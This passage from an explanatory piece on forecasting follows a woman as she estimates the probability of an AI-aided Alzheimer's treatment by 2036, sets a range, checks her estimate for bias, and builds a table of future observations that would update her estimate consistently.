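She then sets the ends of her range separately. For the low end, she imagines that 2036 has passed without a treatment. Perhaps the best drugs worked in animals but not in people, and each failed trial took years. She chooses 0.05. For the high end, she imagines that the treatment exists and asks how it was developed. Perhaps AI found a drug in 2028 that worked so well that a two-year trial with a few hundred patients was enough. She chooses 0.3.

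To estimate O, she supposes that regulators have approved the treatment. AI that good at biology would probably also make the disease easier to diagnose, but the treatment might be expensive, and doctors might have to start it before most patients notice any symptoms. She puts O between 0.4 and 0.8, with 0.6 as her best estimate. The probability of the whole belief is then 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09, with a range from 0.02 to 0.24.

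Her first guess of 0.6 is far outside that range, so she looks for the reason. She had been picturing the day of the announcement and badly wanted it to come. She also checks for excessive pessimism, because two drugs have already failed to help her mother, and expecting little from the next one might protect her from disappointment. She asks what probability she would give to an equally difficult treatment for a disease that nobody in her family has. Her answer is still about 0.15, so she keeps that estimate.

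Now she works out what would change her mind, starting with a large trial of an AI-designed Alzheimer's drug. She imagines 1,000 futures. T comes true in 150 of them, and in 135 of those such a trial has begun by the end of 2030. T fails in the other 850, but a trial has begun in 255 of those, because many drugs fail late. If she sees a trial begin, she is in one of 390 futures, and T comes true in 135, or 35 per cent. If she doesn't, she is in one of the other 610, and T comes true in only 15, or about 2 per cent. She multiplies by 0.6 to get the new estimates for the whole belief, and works out the other rows similarly.

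| Observation by the end of 2030 | Chance she gives it | Whole belief if it happens (now 0.09) | Whole belief if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A large trial of an AI-designed Alzheimer's drug begins** | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| **An AI-designed drug for any disease passes a large final-stage trial** | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| **Most people in her country with early Alzheimer's get a diagnosis within three months** | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
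| **AI sets another record in mathematics** | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

O would rise from 0.6 to 0.75 if diagnosis became faster and fall to 0.5 if it didn't. Another record in mathematics would hardly change her estimate because she already expects one.

In each row, the two possible new estimates, weighted by their chances, must average to her present 0.09. For the Alzheimer's trial, 0.39 × 0.21 + 0.61 × 0.01 is about 0.09. If good news would raise her estimate and bad news would leave it unchanged, her present estimate would be too low. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example for someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25 per cent. An observation with a 20 per cent chance would lower that estimate to 6.2 per cent, and its absence would raise the estimate to 29.7 per cent. The weighted average is again 25 per cent.

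She shouldn't simply add up the changes from several rows. If an AI-designed drug for another disease passed its trial, a trial for Alzheimer's would become more likely, so the start of an Alzheimer's trial would surprise her less and should change her estimate less.

She writes down the table and sets a reminder to check it every January. A probability of 0.09 is too low for her to stop saving for her own care in old age, but it may be high enough for her to volunteer for a trial, which needs participants before anyone knows whether the drug works.
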